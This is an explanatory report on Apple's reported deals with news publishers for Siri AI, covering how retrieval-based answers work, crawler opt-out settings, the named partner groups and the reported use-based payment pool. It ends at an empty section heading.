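# Apple's November 2026 partnerships with news publishers for Siri AI

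## What Siri AI is and how it answers a question about the news

On 30 November 2026, Apple announced commercial partnerships with 21 named news groups, including the Associated Press, the BBC and CNN. Its assistant, Siri AI, will use their past and current reporting to answer questions. Answers link to their sources, so users can go to the publisher's site or app. Apple said the deals would make answers "even more timely and accurate" and continue its support for journalism, but it did not publish what it pays or any measurement of accuracy.

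Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has built into its devices since 2011. Siri AI is the rebuilt version. It is an AI assistant, a program built on a language model (software that produces text after training on a great deal of it) that replies to questions in its own words. Apple unveiled it on 8 June 2026 and gave developers a test version the same day. The public got it as a beta, a release Apple does not yet consider finished, with the yearly software updates of 14 September. At that point it worked only in English. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* gave the plan for the next five languages, and Apple announced more languages on 26 October.

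News falls under what Apple calls "broad world knowledge", a term it uses for looking things up rather than for what the model has learned. In the release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) described this as getting up-to-date information from the web on virtually any topic and generating an answer. Its examples were the next solar eclipse and the date when a musician comes to town. Apple uses a different term, "personal context understanding", for searches through the user's own messages, emails and photos.

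### Training and retrieval

Before releasing a language model, the developer trains it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, until it predicts that text well. Apple's smallest current model has three billion parameters. These numbers do not change until the developer trains the model again, which takes weeks or months, so a model that finished training in the spring has no information about an election result declared this morning. If a user asks about the result, the model may decline to answer, or it may write a plausible sentence based on older material that the user cannot easily distinguish from a news report.

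Retrieval fills the gap by fetching relevant documents when the question arrives and putting them, or passages from them, into the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from this text, and its parameters do not change. How current the answer is depends on how current the documents are. For the answer to be right, the search has to find suitable documents, the documents have to be correct, and the model has to represent them accurately.

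The difference between training and retrieval also matters to publishers commercially, because a licensing deal can cover either or both. Once an article has been used in training, nobody can later tell which answers it influenced. When an assistant fetches an article for an answer, it can include a link, and the assistant's owner can count how often the article is used. In its announcement of 30 November, Apple described integrating reporting into responses, which is retrieval, and did not mention training. In a technical account of its models, Apple lists the training material only by type: publicly available information, data licensed or bought from third parties, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

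### One question, step by step

Apple has never published a full description of what happens when a user asks an iPhone a question about the news, such as what the central bank decided this morning. This outline therefore relies on Apple's press releases, two privacy notices, a press briefing and a support page for people who run websites.

The system must first work out what sort of request it has received. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, told reporters that software called the System Orchestrator sends each query to a model on the device or on a server, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. In Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), Amar Subramanya, the company's vice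 president of AI, said the goal was to match every request to the model with the best response and the least delay. Apple has not documented which model takes news questions, or how the system recognises that a question needs fresh information. In comparable assistants, a model usually makes that judgement and rewrites the question as one or more search queries. Storyboard18's *Apple enters AI search race with 'World Knowledge Answers'* described a "planner" for interpreting queries among Apple's plans in 2025. That is consistent with this approach, but a plan from a year before release is weak evidence about the finished product.

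In its privacy notice of 14 September, Apple writes that Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features across its devices, can use Search to fetch up-to-date information from the web, such as when a user asks Siri about current events. Search is Apple's own system. Federighi told the reporters that answers on current events come through a "World Knowledge Service" that Apple had been building for several years, and that it is not built on Google Search.

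Apple promises that its AI servers do not keep a user's request and that nobody, including Apple, can read it. The search query has weaker protection. Apple's *Search & Privacy* notice of 26 October says that when Siri searches the web, it may send all or part of the request to Apple, and Apple may store it, though without a link to the user's account.

Next the system needs documents. Apple tells website owners that it may use pages collected by its crawler as "additional context and up-to-date content" when a model generates an answer. It lists relevance to the search terms, the number and quality of links from other pages, how users have engaged with results, approximate location and page design as factors in ranking web results, but doesn't say how much each one counts. Apple also hasn't said whether partner publishers' articles rank above other sites' articles on the same event, or how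 partners' articles reach the system. News agencies commonly deliver stories to customers through a direct feed, which would bring the central bank's decision to Apple within minutes, but wider permission to crawl publishers' sites would also fit the announcement.

A model then writes the answer from the question and the retrieved text. Apple's documentation supports this description but doesn't specify how many documents the model receives, whether it gets whole articles or extracts, or whether anything checks the draft against the sources before the user sees it.

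The source links come last. In the November release, Apple states that responses "include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", but on its page for website owners it writes that answers "may include" them. Apple has not documented how the system chooses the links. Some assistants have the model mark a source as it writes each statement. Others attach the pages that the search returned, so a link shows only that the page was available to the model, which is weaker evidence that it supports the sentence above it. Apple does seem able to tally which sites it draws on, because it reserves the right to share non-personal, aggregated data with publishers about the websites used for Search responses.

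### Apple's models and Google's Gemini

Sources appear to disagree about whose technology writes the answer. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models, the language and image models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is the name of both Google's family of models and the assistant that runs on them. Five months later, Federighi told reporters that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", but PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, describes Siri AI as running on Gemini models.

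Most of the conflict goes away when we separate how Apple made the models from how it runs them. Apple calls its five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Subramanya said at the June briefing that Apple trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. In this technique, which engineers call distillation, a strong model's answers serve as training examples for another model. The new model then runs by itself, without needing to send requests to Gemini.

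Two of the five models run on the user's device. The smaller has three billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion but activates only one to four billion at a time so that it can run on a phone. The other three run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system that processes a request and then discards it. One makes and edits images, AFM 3 Cloud does most of the general work, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, unlike the other two, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, where Apple keeps control of the software. If the orchestrator sends a news question to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model writes the answer on a machine in a Google data centre, but Google's assistant and search engine are not involved.

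Apple has not fully explained what Google contributed to its models. The January wording, "based on" Gemini, is a broader claim than "refined using outputs from" Gemini. Subramanya's remark about training covered the four smaller models but not AFM 3 Cloud Pro, whose quality he called "similar" to that of Google's best. Apple also says all its models shared "a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but it does not say what Google contributed to that foundation. The companies did not disclose the price either, as *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* noted in its report of the January deal.

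Apple reports that its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7 per cent of general text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7 per cent. That is a large gain, but it is not direct evidence of how well the model answers questions about news, where much of the risk lies in the search and the use of sources. None of the published results separately measure answers about current events.

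### Applebot, and why a site without a deal can appear

Applebot is Apple's web crawler, a program that visits web pages and collects their contents for an index. According to PPC Land's history of the crawler, a developer named Jan Moesen spotted its visits in November 2014, and Apple confirmed its purpose in May 2015. For years, Apple used it for ordinary search results in Siri and elsewhere. On 8 June 2026, the day Apple unveiled Siri AI, it rewrote Applebot's documentation to add that Apple may also use the pages to train its models and give them context for answers.

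Website owners have several settings, and none overrides the others. Two go in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The others go on individual pages. The table is based on Apple's current documentation and applies to sites that have no contract with Apple.

| What the site does | Can Applebot collect the page? | Can Apple train models on it? | Can Siri AI write an answer from it? |
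|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bars Applebot in robots.txt | No | Not from new visits | Not from new visits |
| Bars Applebot-Extended in robots.txt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adds the "nosnippet" tag to the page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marks the page as paywalled | Yes | Yes | No |

Applebot-Extended is a label that a site can put in its robots.txt file to refuse training. Apple introduced it in June 2024. Despite its name, it is not a crawler, and it governs only what Apple does with pages that Applebot has already collected. A publisher that has never heard of it allows training by default, and many news organisations seem to have been in that position. A survey by the data journalist Ben Welsh, reported by PPC Land, found that 294 of 1,167 mostly English-language news sites, about a quarter, refused Apple in this way, while 53 per cent blocked OpenAI's crawler. Adding the label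 does not remove an article from a model that Apple has already trained.

If a regional newspaper bars Applebot-Extended and has never spoken to Apple, Applebot still collects its open pages. When someone asks about a fire in the town, Siri AI can fetch the newspaper's story, write an answer from it and link to it, and Apple's published rules allow all of this. A newspaper may let Applebot in without having made a decision about Apple, because Applebot follows a site's instructions for Google's crawler if there are none for Apple's, and a newspaper that depends partly on search traffic has good reason to let Google in. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, set 15 September 2026 as the date from which it would block some crawlers by default on newly registered sites. The block covers pages with advertising and applies to crawlers that also collect for training,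 and Cloudflare named Applebot as one of them.

A publisher can therefore appear in an answer without having a deal with Apple. Apple has not explained what its partners supply beyond what its crawler could already collect, but its documentation suggests that paywalled articles may be part of it. Siri AI's answers exclude pages that a site marks as paywalled, and several partners, including The Washington Post and the Telegraph, put much of their reporting behind a subscription. A contract could open those pages to Siri AI. Apple may also want the deals because its crawler reaches less of the web than Google's. Cloudflare data reported in January 2026 showed Google's crawler reaching 14.87 times as many distinct web addresses as Applebot over two months, so Apple has more to gain than Google from publishers that deliver their work directly.

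### Who could use it on 30 November

On the day of the announcement, Apple listed Siri AI as available in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on devices that support Apple Intelligence and run version 27.2 or later of its software. Among iPhones, the 15 Pro models and all models from the iPhone 16 on support Apple Intelligence. Apple excluded China when it introduced the assistant in June, while it worked through regulatory requirements there.

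In the European Union, Siri AI runs on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches, so iPhone users in France can't use it even though Apple offers it in French. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27 and iPadOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition among large platforms. Apple says that regulators' reading of the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps. The European Commission denies that the law blocks Siri AI and attributes the delay to Apple's own decision, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026).

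Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI. For everyone else, Apple applies daily usage limits to features that depend on its servers, including Siri AI, and plans to sell expanded access later. It does not specify the limits, which may vary with the complexity of the request and the load on the system. Apple writes on its support page that it will introduce the limits "in the future", which differs from the timing in its release. According to Apple's published usage terms, a user who reaches a limit may lose the feature or get a reduced version of it until the limit resets.

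## What Apple and the publishers have said, and who is on the list

Most of the public information about the deals comes from Apple's press release of 30 November, which has four paragraphs and a list of conditions for using Siri AI. In it, Apple makes promises about what the assistant will do and claims about how good the results will be. Anyone with a suitable iPhone can check whether an answer comes with links, but finding out whether answers have become more accurate takes a systematic test.

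### What Apple promised

Apple promises to use partners' "past and real-time reporting" in Siri AI's answers. Real-time reporting helps with news such as this morning's election result, while past reporting gives background, such as how a court case began or what a minister said about a tax two years ago. Apple does not specify how far back the archives go. It also refers to "select news publications", which leaves open whether a deal with a group covers all its titles. Condé Nast publishes The New Yorker, Wired and Vogue, but Apple names only the company.

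Apple promises source links for Siri AI as a whole, without restricting them to partners or to news. On the day of the announcement, Scire (2026) asked Siri AI for news around Boston and reported the result in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, an article for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the news business. The answer linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations, none of which is on Apple's list, so the deals did not introduce the links. Apple also doesn't promise in the release that partners will get more links than other sites, or more prominent ones.

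Apple says it will add "global and regional publishers" with locally relevant news as Siri AI reaches more countries. It has not said how many publishers it will add, in which countries or when. A couple of new partners would fulfil this promise, so the promise is a poor guide to how broad the programme will become.

### What Apple claimed and what it left out

The main claim is that the deals help to make answers "even more timely and accurate", but Apple gives no measurements of the answers with or without the deals. Testing the claim would require asking Siri AI the same questions with and without the partners' reporting and having people check the answers against the facts. Comparing answers from before and after 30 November would be a weaker test, because the public had been using Siri AI for only 11 weeks by then, it was still in beta, and any improvement could come from other changes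 Apple made to the software.

The claim is more plausible for timeliness than for accuracy. A direct feed of partners' stories, if Apple has one, should make answers more timely, but having more articles doesn't prevent errors in searching them or writing the answer.

Some news coverage repeated the claim as fact. Welch (2026) wrote in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push* that the partnerships "will result in" more accurate and up-to-date responses. Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026) also repeats the promise of links. Both articles draw on Apple's announcement, so neither independently confirms how the product performs.

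Apple also describes the deals as a continuation of its "long-standing support" for journalism. It has dealt with publishers for years through Apple News, which gathers articles from many of them, and has offered a subscription version, Apple News+, since 2019. But according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026), some publishers were unhappy with those deals and ended them. CNN removed its stories from Apple News in November 2025 while the two companies continued to discuss a new contract, as Tani (2025) reported in *CNN drops out of Apple News feed, for now*. A year later, CNN is a partner for Siri AI, which shows that the two companies could still do business, but not whether publishers have found Apple's support worthwhile.

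The release gives no sums of money and does not contain the word "pay", although "commercial partnerships" implies payment. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the deals who describe payment based on use. Apple did not respond to Scire's request for comment.

Apple also gives no start dates for individual publishers, writing only that the programme "begins with participation from" the groups it names. The Associated Press (2026) gives this information for its own reporting in *AP news is now available through Siri AI*. Start dates for the others would help anyone testing the assistant. If an answer on 1 December about a British by-election contains no BBC link, Siri AI may have selected another source, or Apple may not have connected the BBC's reporting yet.

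Apple's contracts with the publishers may cover training as well as retrieval, even though its press release doesn't mention training. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) relays an India Today report that participating publishers can stop Apple from training models on their stories and still appear in Siri AI's answers. Thesis9, a small analysis site, could not confirm this with Apple or the publishers. If the report is right, the companies discussed training, and some publishers may have allowed it.

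### The 21 named groups

The table lists each group under its main business, though some fit more than one row. Hearst owns newspapers and television stations as well as magazines, and USA TODAY Co. publishes a national newspaper alongside its local ones.

| Type | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| News agency | Associated Press | |
| Public broadcaster | | Australian Broadcasting Corporation (Australia); BBC (United Kingdom); RNZ (New Zealand) |
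| National or big-city newspaper | Los Angeles Times; The Washington Post | The Chosun Daily (South Korea); The Globe and Mail, Toronto Star (Canada); The Guardian, Telegraph (United Kingdom) |
| Magazine or magazine group | The Atlantic; Condé Nast; Hearst; People Inc.; Sports Illustrated | |
| Local chain | USA TODAY Co. | Postmedia (Canada) |
| Digital or cable outlet | Axios; CNN; Newsmax | |

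Twenty-one is a minimum, because Apple ends its list with "and many more". Welch therefore counted "at least 21", and Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* gives "more than 20". Counting titles instead of entries would produce a much higher figure for USA TODAY Co., which is a single entry although Apple names five of its newspapers, and for several other groups.

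Twelve of the groups are American. Canada and the United Kingdom have three each, and Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have one each.

Apple must be buying more than access to paywalled articles, because the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ let anyone read their sites without a subscription. Apple may want a faster feed from them, older material, or permission that they can't withdraw by changing their crawler settings. Thesis9 suggests a legal motive, because other AI companies face lawsuits from publishers and paying for access makes a lawsuit less likely.

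### Six languages, but mostly English-language partners

Siri AI works in six languages, but 20 of the 21 named groups come from countries where English is the main language. The exception is The Chosun Daily, the English name of the Chosun Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper published mainly in Korean, with an English edition. Apple doesn't specify which edition it will use. Apple names no group from Japan, France, Spain, Portugal or Latin America.

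The list may cover more languages than it appears to, because some of the groups also publish in languages other than English. CNN (2026) lists CNN en Español, its Spanish-language service, in the menu of its press site. The BBC has long published news in Spanish and Portuguese, and Condé Nast has French, Japanese and Spanish editions of Vogue. Whether Siri AI will draw on any of these depends on which titles Apple means by "select news publications".

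A language model can also read an article in English and answer in French, so the deals may still help a user who asks in French about an American election. The shortage will matter more for local subjects. French speakers in Quebec, for example, aren't subject to the EU restrictions that keep Siri AI off iPhones in France, but all three Canadian partners publish mainly in English. To answer a question about a school board in Quebec City, Siri AI will probably have to rely on whatever French-language sites its crawler can reach, as it did before the deals. Apple's promise of more regional partners suggests that it knows about this gap.

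### Local news and the missing names

The local coverage comes largely through chains. Apple names four of USA TODAY Co.'s local titles: The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean. Postmedia provides similar coverage in Canada, with newspapers in cities such as Calgary and Ottawa. Chains are convenient for Apple because one contract can cover newspapers in many cities. The single-city newspapers Apple names, the Los Angeles Times and the Toronto Star, serve very large cities, and none of the 21 is a small independent local newspaper.

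Elsewhere, Siri AI can fall back on local outlets that have no named deal, as it did when Scire asked about Boston. Apple's announcement includes no share of the money for those outlets.

The New York Times is the most prominent outlet missing from the initial list. Thesis9 reports its absence, citing India Today. Because Apple's list is incomplete, a missing name doesn't prove that there is no deal. It is stronger evidence for The New York Times than for a television station in Boston, because Apple would have had much more reason to mention a contract with the Times.

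### The Guardian and Newsmax

The list ranges politically from The Guardian, on the British liberal left, to the conservative Telegraph and Newsmax, an American cable channel on the right. Newsmax drew the sharpest criticism. Darcy (2026) pointed out in *Apple’s Rotten Source*, published in the media newsletter Status, that Newsmax had spread lies about the 2020 American election and later paid tens of millions of dollars to settle defamation suits brought by the voting technology companies Smartmatic and Dominion.

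Apple said it made the deals to provide more accurate answers, and Darcy argues that a company seeking accuracy should not go to an outlet with that record. According to Darcy, the choice outraged news executives, one of whom called Apple "rotten to the core", and a former Apple executive joined in the criticism. The quotation doesn't establish how many other news executives agreed or whether the speaker's company had signed with Apple.

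A broad list can help. A user who asks how American conservatives have reacted to a new law will get a better answer if Siri AI can read what conservatives read. The danger is in relying on Newsmax to establish what happened. The partners' reports could conflict on, for example, whether there was fraud in an election. Apple has not explained how Siri AI would choose between them, or whether an outlet's record of errors counts. Apple's published factors for ranking web results do not include past accuracy.

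Newsmax's place on the list also doesn't show how often its reporting will appear in Siri's answers. Its reporting could have appeared without a contract, like that of any site that lets Apple's crawler in. The deal makes Newsmax a paid partner and may give Apple more of its material. Only repeated tests on political questions could show whether the deal has changed Siri's answers.

### What the publishers and their trade body said

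The Associated Press announced its "new commercial agreement" on the same day as Apple. Kristin Heitmann, the agency's chief revenue officer, said that technology companies rely on AP because accurate answers start with factual and independent reporting. She also called it crucial that these companies develop commercial models that protect intellectual property and provide "fair compensation". She did not describe Apple's terms as fair or give any details of them, although her remarks imply that they are fair.

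The statement is also vague about what AP will deliver. The agency sells text, photographs, video, audio and data, but it says only that it will make its "trusted news and information" available to Siri AI's users. AP also supplies its stories to other news organisations, so Siri AI may find the same story on several sites. Neither company has explained whether the link would then go to AP or to a newspaper that reprinted the story.

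CNN also said that the agreement fits its strategy of protecting its intellectual property, according to Thesis9, which cites the entertainment news site Deadline. That strategy includes a multi-year partnership with Google, which CNN announced in October. Thesis9 found no statements from the British partners in the pages it reviewed, but it was writing only a day after the Apple announcement.

Apple's release is about better answers for users and does not mention intellectual property or compensation. AP and CNN also aim their statements at other AI companies, which they would like to see pay for news.

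These statements are good evidence that the deals exist. Apple would be foolish to invent contracts that well-known news organisations could quickly deny, and both Apple and AP have confirmed their agreement. The statements are much weaker evidence that the deals work well. Apple wants people to trust its assistant, and a publisher that has just signed a contract has little reason to criticise it in public, so the fact that both sides praise the arrangement adds almost no evidence that it is a good one.

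The News/Media Alliance, which represents American news and magazine publishers, reported the deals on its website the same day. Its post, *Apple Announces Partnership with News Organizations to Expand access to News Content* (2026), has a headline close to Apple's own and a summary that restates the announcement. The Alliance stated its general position more clearly when it responded to a settlement between the AI company Anthropic and a group of authors. Its president, Danielle Coffey, said then that AI companies must compensate the people whose work they use, and that big technology companies need to work with publishers "in a sustainable way". Apple's commercial deals are in line with the first demand, but whether they meet the second depends on their terms.

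Editor and Publisher, an American trade magazine, says the agreements raise questions about publishers' negotiating power. A small newspaper has little, because Apple can leave it off the list without most users noticing and may still be able to use the paper's open pages.

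## What reporters have learned about how Apple pays

Apple disclosed no financial terms when it announced the deals, as Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* noted. The publicly known details of the payments come from two news organisations that relied on unnamed sources. In August, during the talks, The Wall Street Journal described Apple's offers, and on 30 November The Information described the finished deals. Many other outlets repeated these reports, and some changed the details.

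### The two original reports

Alexandra Bruell reported in the Journal on 12 August 2026 that Apple had approached publishers about multiyear agreements to give Siri AI access to current news, according to The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year*. In *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, Mendes quotes the Journal's report that Apple had proposed a "variable compensation plan", under which it would pay publishers when it used their content, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget" for the payments. The Journal attributed both points to "some of the people" familiar with the talks. Apple declined to comment.

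Apple could have changed these terms before anyone signed, and the word "possible" suggests it had not settled on a budget. The November deals show that the Journal's sources were right about the negotiations, which makes the rest of their account more credible. But Apple has never confirmed the budget.

The Information, citing two people familiar with the deals, reported that Apple would pay publishers from a pool of money it had set aside, according to how much it used their content.

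Both reports say that payment depends on use, so this is the best supported of the reported terms. The reports may not be fully independent, because the same person could have spoken to both outlets. Only The Information reported the pool, citing two sources. Someone "familiar with the deals" could work for Apple or for a publisher. An executive at a publisher would know that company's contract but not necessarily whether Apple had offered others the same terms.

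The Journal disclosed that its parent company, News Corp, has an agreement to supply news through Apple's services. The Next Web points out that this does not make the Journal's report wrong, and that nearly every outlet that covers AI licensing is also negotiating over licensing.

TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* (2026), MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* and other articles from August summarise the Journal's report, so they don't independently confirm its claims.

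### The $100 million figure

A nine-figure sum can be anything from $100 million to just under $1 billion. PhoneArena turned the Journal's phrase into a "$100+ million deal" and, a few lines later, "hundreds of millions of dollars." Katz (2026) described one budget for all the payments, but readers who saw only the headline, *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*, might think each publisher would get a nine-figure contract.

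After the November announcement, Thesis9 found two versions of the sum. India Today, citing the Journal's August report, gave at least $100 million and possibly far more. That is no more specific than "nine-figure", because $100 million is the smallest nine-figure sum. Macworld, citing The Information, described a fixed pool with a $100 million budget, which would be new if it came from The Information's sources. The public summary of The Information's article mentions the pool but no sum. Macworld may have taken the figure from the full article or combined the new report of a pool with the older report of a budget.

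It is also unknown whether the money covers one year or the whole term of the contracts, and the passage in the Journal mentions no period. An equal split of $100 million among the 21 named groups would give each about $4.8 million a year if the sum were annual, or about $1.6 million a year if it covered three years. These figures only show how much the period matters, since Apple's full list is longer than 21 and nobody has reported an equal split.

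The Next Web treats the budget as the most Apple will spend on the whole programme. That reading is reasonable, but Apple could raise the budget as it adds publishers and countries.

### The reported rights to leave and to refuse training

Two other reported terms have weaker support. According to Thesis9, India Today reported that publishers can refuse to let their work be used for training and still appear in Siri AI's answers, and that they can leave if the deal does not work for them financially. Thesis9 names no underlying source for either term.

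Publishers cannot know in advance what they will earn, so a right to leave would be more useful to them than it would be with a guaranteed fee. Multiyear agreements could also include such a right, since long contracts often have break clauses. But nobody has reported how much notice a publisher must give, or whether Apple would have to delete stories it had already received. A publisher that left but still let Applebot visit its open pages could keep appearing in answers without being paid.

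The right to refuse training resembles one Apple already offers every website through Applebot-Extended. Wired found that The Atlantic, the USA Today network and Condé Nast, all now partners, had used this setting, according to 9to5Mac. India Today may therefore have described the public setting rather than a clause in the contracts. If the contracts do contain such a clause, it would matter mainly for articles Apple receives through a direct feed, which a site's instructions to crawlers don't cover.

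### How a pool turns uses into money

If The Information's account is right, a publisher's payment depends on the size of the pool, how often Siri AI uses that publisher's content and how often it uses everyone's:

payment = pool × (the publisher's counted uses ÷ all counted uses)

Apple has not published the actual figures, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the pool is $100 million a year and Apple counts one billion uses. A publisher whose work accounts for 60 million of them has 6 per cent of the total and earns $6 million. The next year, total use grows to 1.5 billion, while use of the publisher's work stays at 60 million. Its share drops to 4 per cent and its payment to $4 million.

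The payment per use is the pool divided by the total number of uses. Publishers get 10 cents per use if there are one billion uses, and 2 cents if there are five billion. A publisher that signs such a contract therefore doesn't know how much it will earn per use until the end of the period.

The August reports could instead mean that Apple pays a fixed price for each use. Cult of Mac read them roughly this way, writing that Apple would pay publishers "every time their content is used or displayed". The table uses illustrative figures throughout to compare a $100 million pool with a fixed price of 10 cents per use, for the same publisher with 60 million uses.

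| All counted uses | Pool: payment per use | Pool: publisher earns | Fixed price: publisher earns | Fixed price: Apple pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 cents | $6 million | $6 million | $100 million |
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 cents | $4 million | $6 million | $150 million |
| 5 billion | 2 cents | $1.2 million | $6 million | $500 million |

If Siri AI became popular, Apple would pay more under a fixed price per use, whereas under a pool its total cost would stay the same and publishers would earn less per use. If people hardly used Siri AI for news, Apple would still pay out the pool's $100 million, but would pay very little under a fixed price.

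Apple may have chosen a mixture, such as paying per use up to a maximum total, which would fit the Journal's report of both variable payments and a budget. If the price were 10 cents per use and the maximum $100 million, the money would run out after one billion uses, and Apple would have to cut the price, raise the maximum or stop paying.

New partners can also reduce what existing ones earn. If a new partner's stories replace those of unpaid sources and add 250 million counted uses to the original billion, the publisher with 60 million uses would have 4.8 per cent of the total and earn $4.8 million instead of $6 million. If the new stories replace those of other partners, the total doesn't change, and only the partners whose stories are replaced lose money. Apple has promised to add publishers, but no outlet has reported whether the pool will grow with the list.

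### What may count as a use

The Next Web points out that Apple has not said how it would count a use. The method could make a publisher's income several times larger or smaller. When someone asks about a central bank decision, Siri AI might retrieve ten articles, take facts from three and link to two, and the user might tap one link. Apple could count any of these as a use.

| Event | What counting it would reward | Who could check the count |
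|---|---|---|
| Siri AI retrieves the article | Covering subjects that people often ask about, even if the answer takes nothing from the article | Apple |
| The answer quotes or paraphrases the article | Supplying the facts in the answer | Apple, though the origin of a fact is hard to establish when several articles contain it |
| The answer links to the article | Being one of the sources the user sees | Apple; outsiders can test samples |
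| The user taps the link | Making people want to read more | Apple, and the publisher through its own traffic records |

Taps are the easiest event for publishers to verify, but few users will tap if the answer already contains all they want to know. If Apple paid by the tap, the publisher would then lose both the visit and the payment. Payment by retrieval would avoid this problem, but Apple would also pay for articles that contributed nothing to the answer.

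If Apple pays publishers based on links, their earnings would depend on how well Siri AI links to its sources. When Scire asked on launch day for the weekend's news, Siri AI named three top stories but linked to no sources for them. Its only two links led to pages on other subjects. The publishers that reported the three stories would have earned nothing from that answer under a link-based system.

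Another difficulty is how to count republished stories. One of the two links in the answer Scire received about Monday's news went to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. USA TODAY Co. is a named partner, but Yahoo is not. Apple could credit the company that wrote the article, or it could count only links to partners' own sites. The choice matters even more to the Associated Press because so many other sites carry its stories.

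Apple must also decide which uses to count in the total. It pays out the whole pool if it counts only partners' uses, but keeps part of it if it counts every source in Siri AI's answers, including sites without a deal. If partners accounted for 40 per cent of all uses, for example, a publisher with 6 per cent of the partners' uses would have 2.4 per cent of all uses. From a $100 million pool, it would earn $6 million under the first method and $2.4 million under the second. The Information's description fits either method.

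Apple probably counts the uses itself, because only Apple can see everything that happens inside Siri AI, and no report mentions an outside auditor. The Next Web argues that publishers can audit payment by use only if they can see the count. If Apple pays from a pool, each publisher would also need to see the total for all publishers, because its payment depends on that too. Without the total, a publisher whose payment fell from $6 million to $4 million could not tell whether Siri AI had used other publishers more or Apple had changed its method.

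### Who gains from payment by use

A fixed pool gives Apple a predictable cost. It can also remove a financial reason to avoid partners' articles. If Apple paid 10 cents each time it used a partner's article, it would save money by favouring open pages from sites without a deal, which would cost it nothing. If Apple instead divides a fixed pool among partners only, one more use of a partner's article moves money to that partner from the others without changing Apple's total cost.

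However, Apple also chooses which articles Siri AI uses. If an update to the search system cut a publisher's share of a $100 million pool from 6 to 5 per cent, the publisher would lose $1 million, even if Apple made the change for unrelated reasons. Guaranteed fees, which the Journal described as the norm in other AI companies' deals, protect publishers from such changes while the contract lasts.

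Thesis9 suggests that a pool could favour large general outlets over smaller or specialist ones. This is likely, because large outlets cover most of the events that many people ask about. A specialist publication on water law might supply 100,000 of one billion uses and earn $10,000 from a $100 million pool. Even if it were the only reliable source for those answers, it would earn the same amount, because the formula counts only the number of uses.

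The formula also doesn't account for what an article cost to produce. An investigation that took six months earns the same per use as a rewritten agency report. Other outlets usually report an investigation's findings within hours, and if Siri AI draws on their versions, they get the payment. A publisher could earn more from the pool by publishing many quick articles on popular questions, if Siri AI used them.

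Large outlets do not automatically do well, though. Most of the 21 groups will cover a big election, for example, but Siri AI needs only a few of their articles to answer a question about it. A regional newspaper with the only report on a local flood has less competition, although fewer people will ask about the flood.

The Next Web notes that under payment by use, publishers earn money in proportion to the number of questions people ask Siri AI, and iPhone users in the European Union cannot ask it any questions. An Italian newspaper could sign a deal today but would earn little from its readers in Italy.

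### What music streaming suggests

Music services have divided money in proportion to use for years. Spotify, for example, sets aside part of its revenue for the owners of recordings and pays them by their share of all streams, not at a fixed price per stream. Economists call this method pro rata. Spotify's pool grows when more people subscribe. Apple has reportedly set aside a sum for Siri AI, but the reports don't link it to the number of users or to Apple's revenue.

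Pro rata division gives heavy users more influence over where the money goes. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $10 to the pool. One plays a pop singer 90 times in a month, and the other plays a jazz trio 10 times. The singer has 90 per cent of the streams and gets $18, while the trio gets $2. So $8 of the jazz listener's money goes to a singer they never played. Under the main alternative, which economists call user-centric, the service divides each subscriber's money separately, and the singer and the trio get $10 each.

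The same thing would happen with news. Someone who asks Siri AI for football news 30 times a day would direct 30 times as much of the pool as someone who asks one question a day about local politics. Dividing the money by user would help outlets with small but loyal audiences. But it would require Apple to count each person's uses separately, which would be awkward for a company that promises not to link stored searches to users' accounts.

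Pro rata payment also attracts fraud. On music streaming services, people have used automated accounts to play their own tracks repeatedly, and because the pool is limited, the money comes from other musicians. A dishonest publisher could similarly use software to ask Siri AI questions that only its own articles answer. Apple's daily limits on each account's usage make this harder.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, and the money that less popular tracks would have earned goes to the tracks that qualify. Apple could set a similar minimum for publishers, which would spare it many tiny payments but exclude the outlets that earn least. There are no reports that it has.

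### What Apple has paid publishers before

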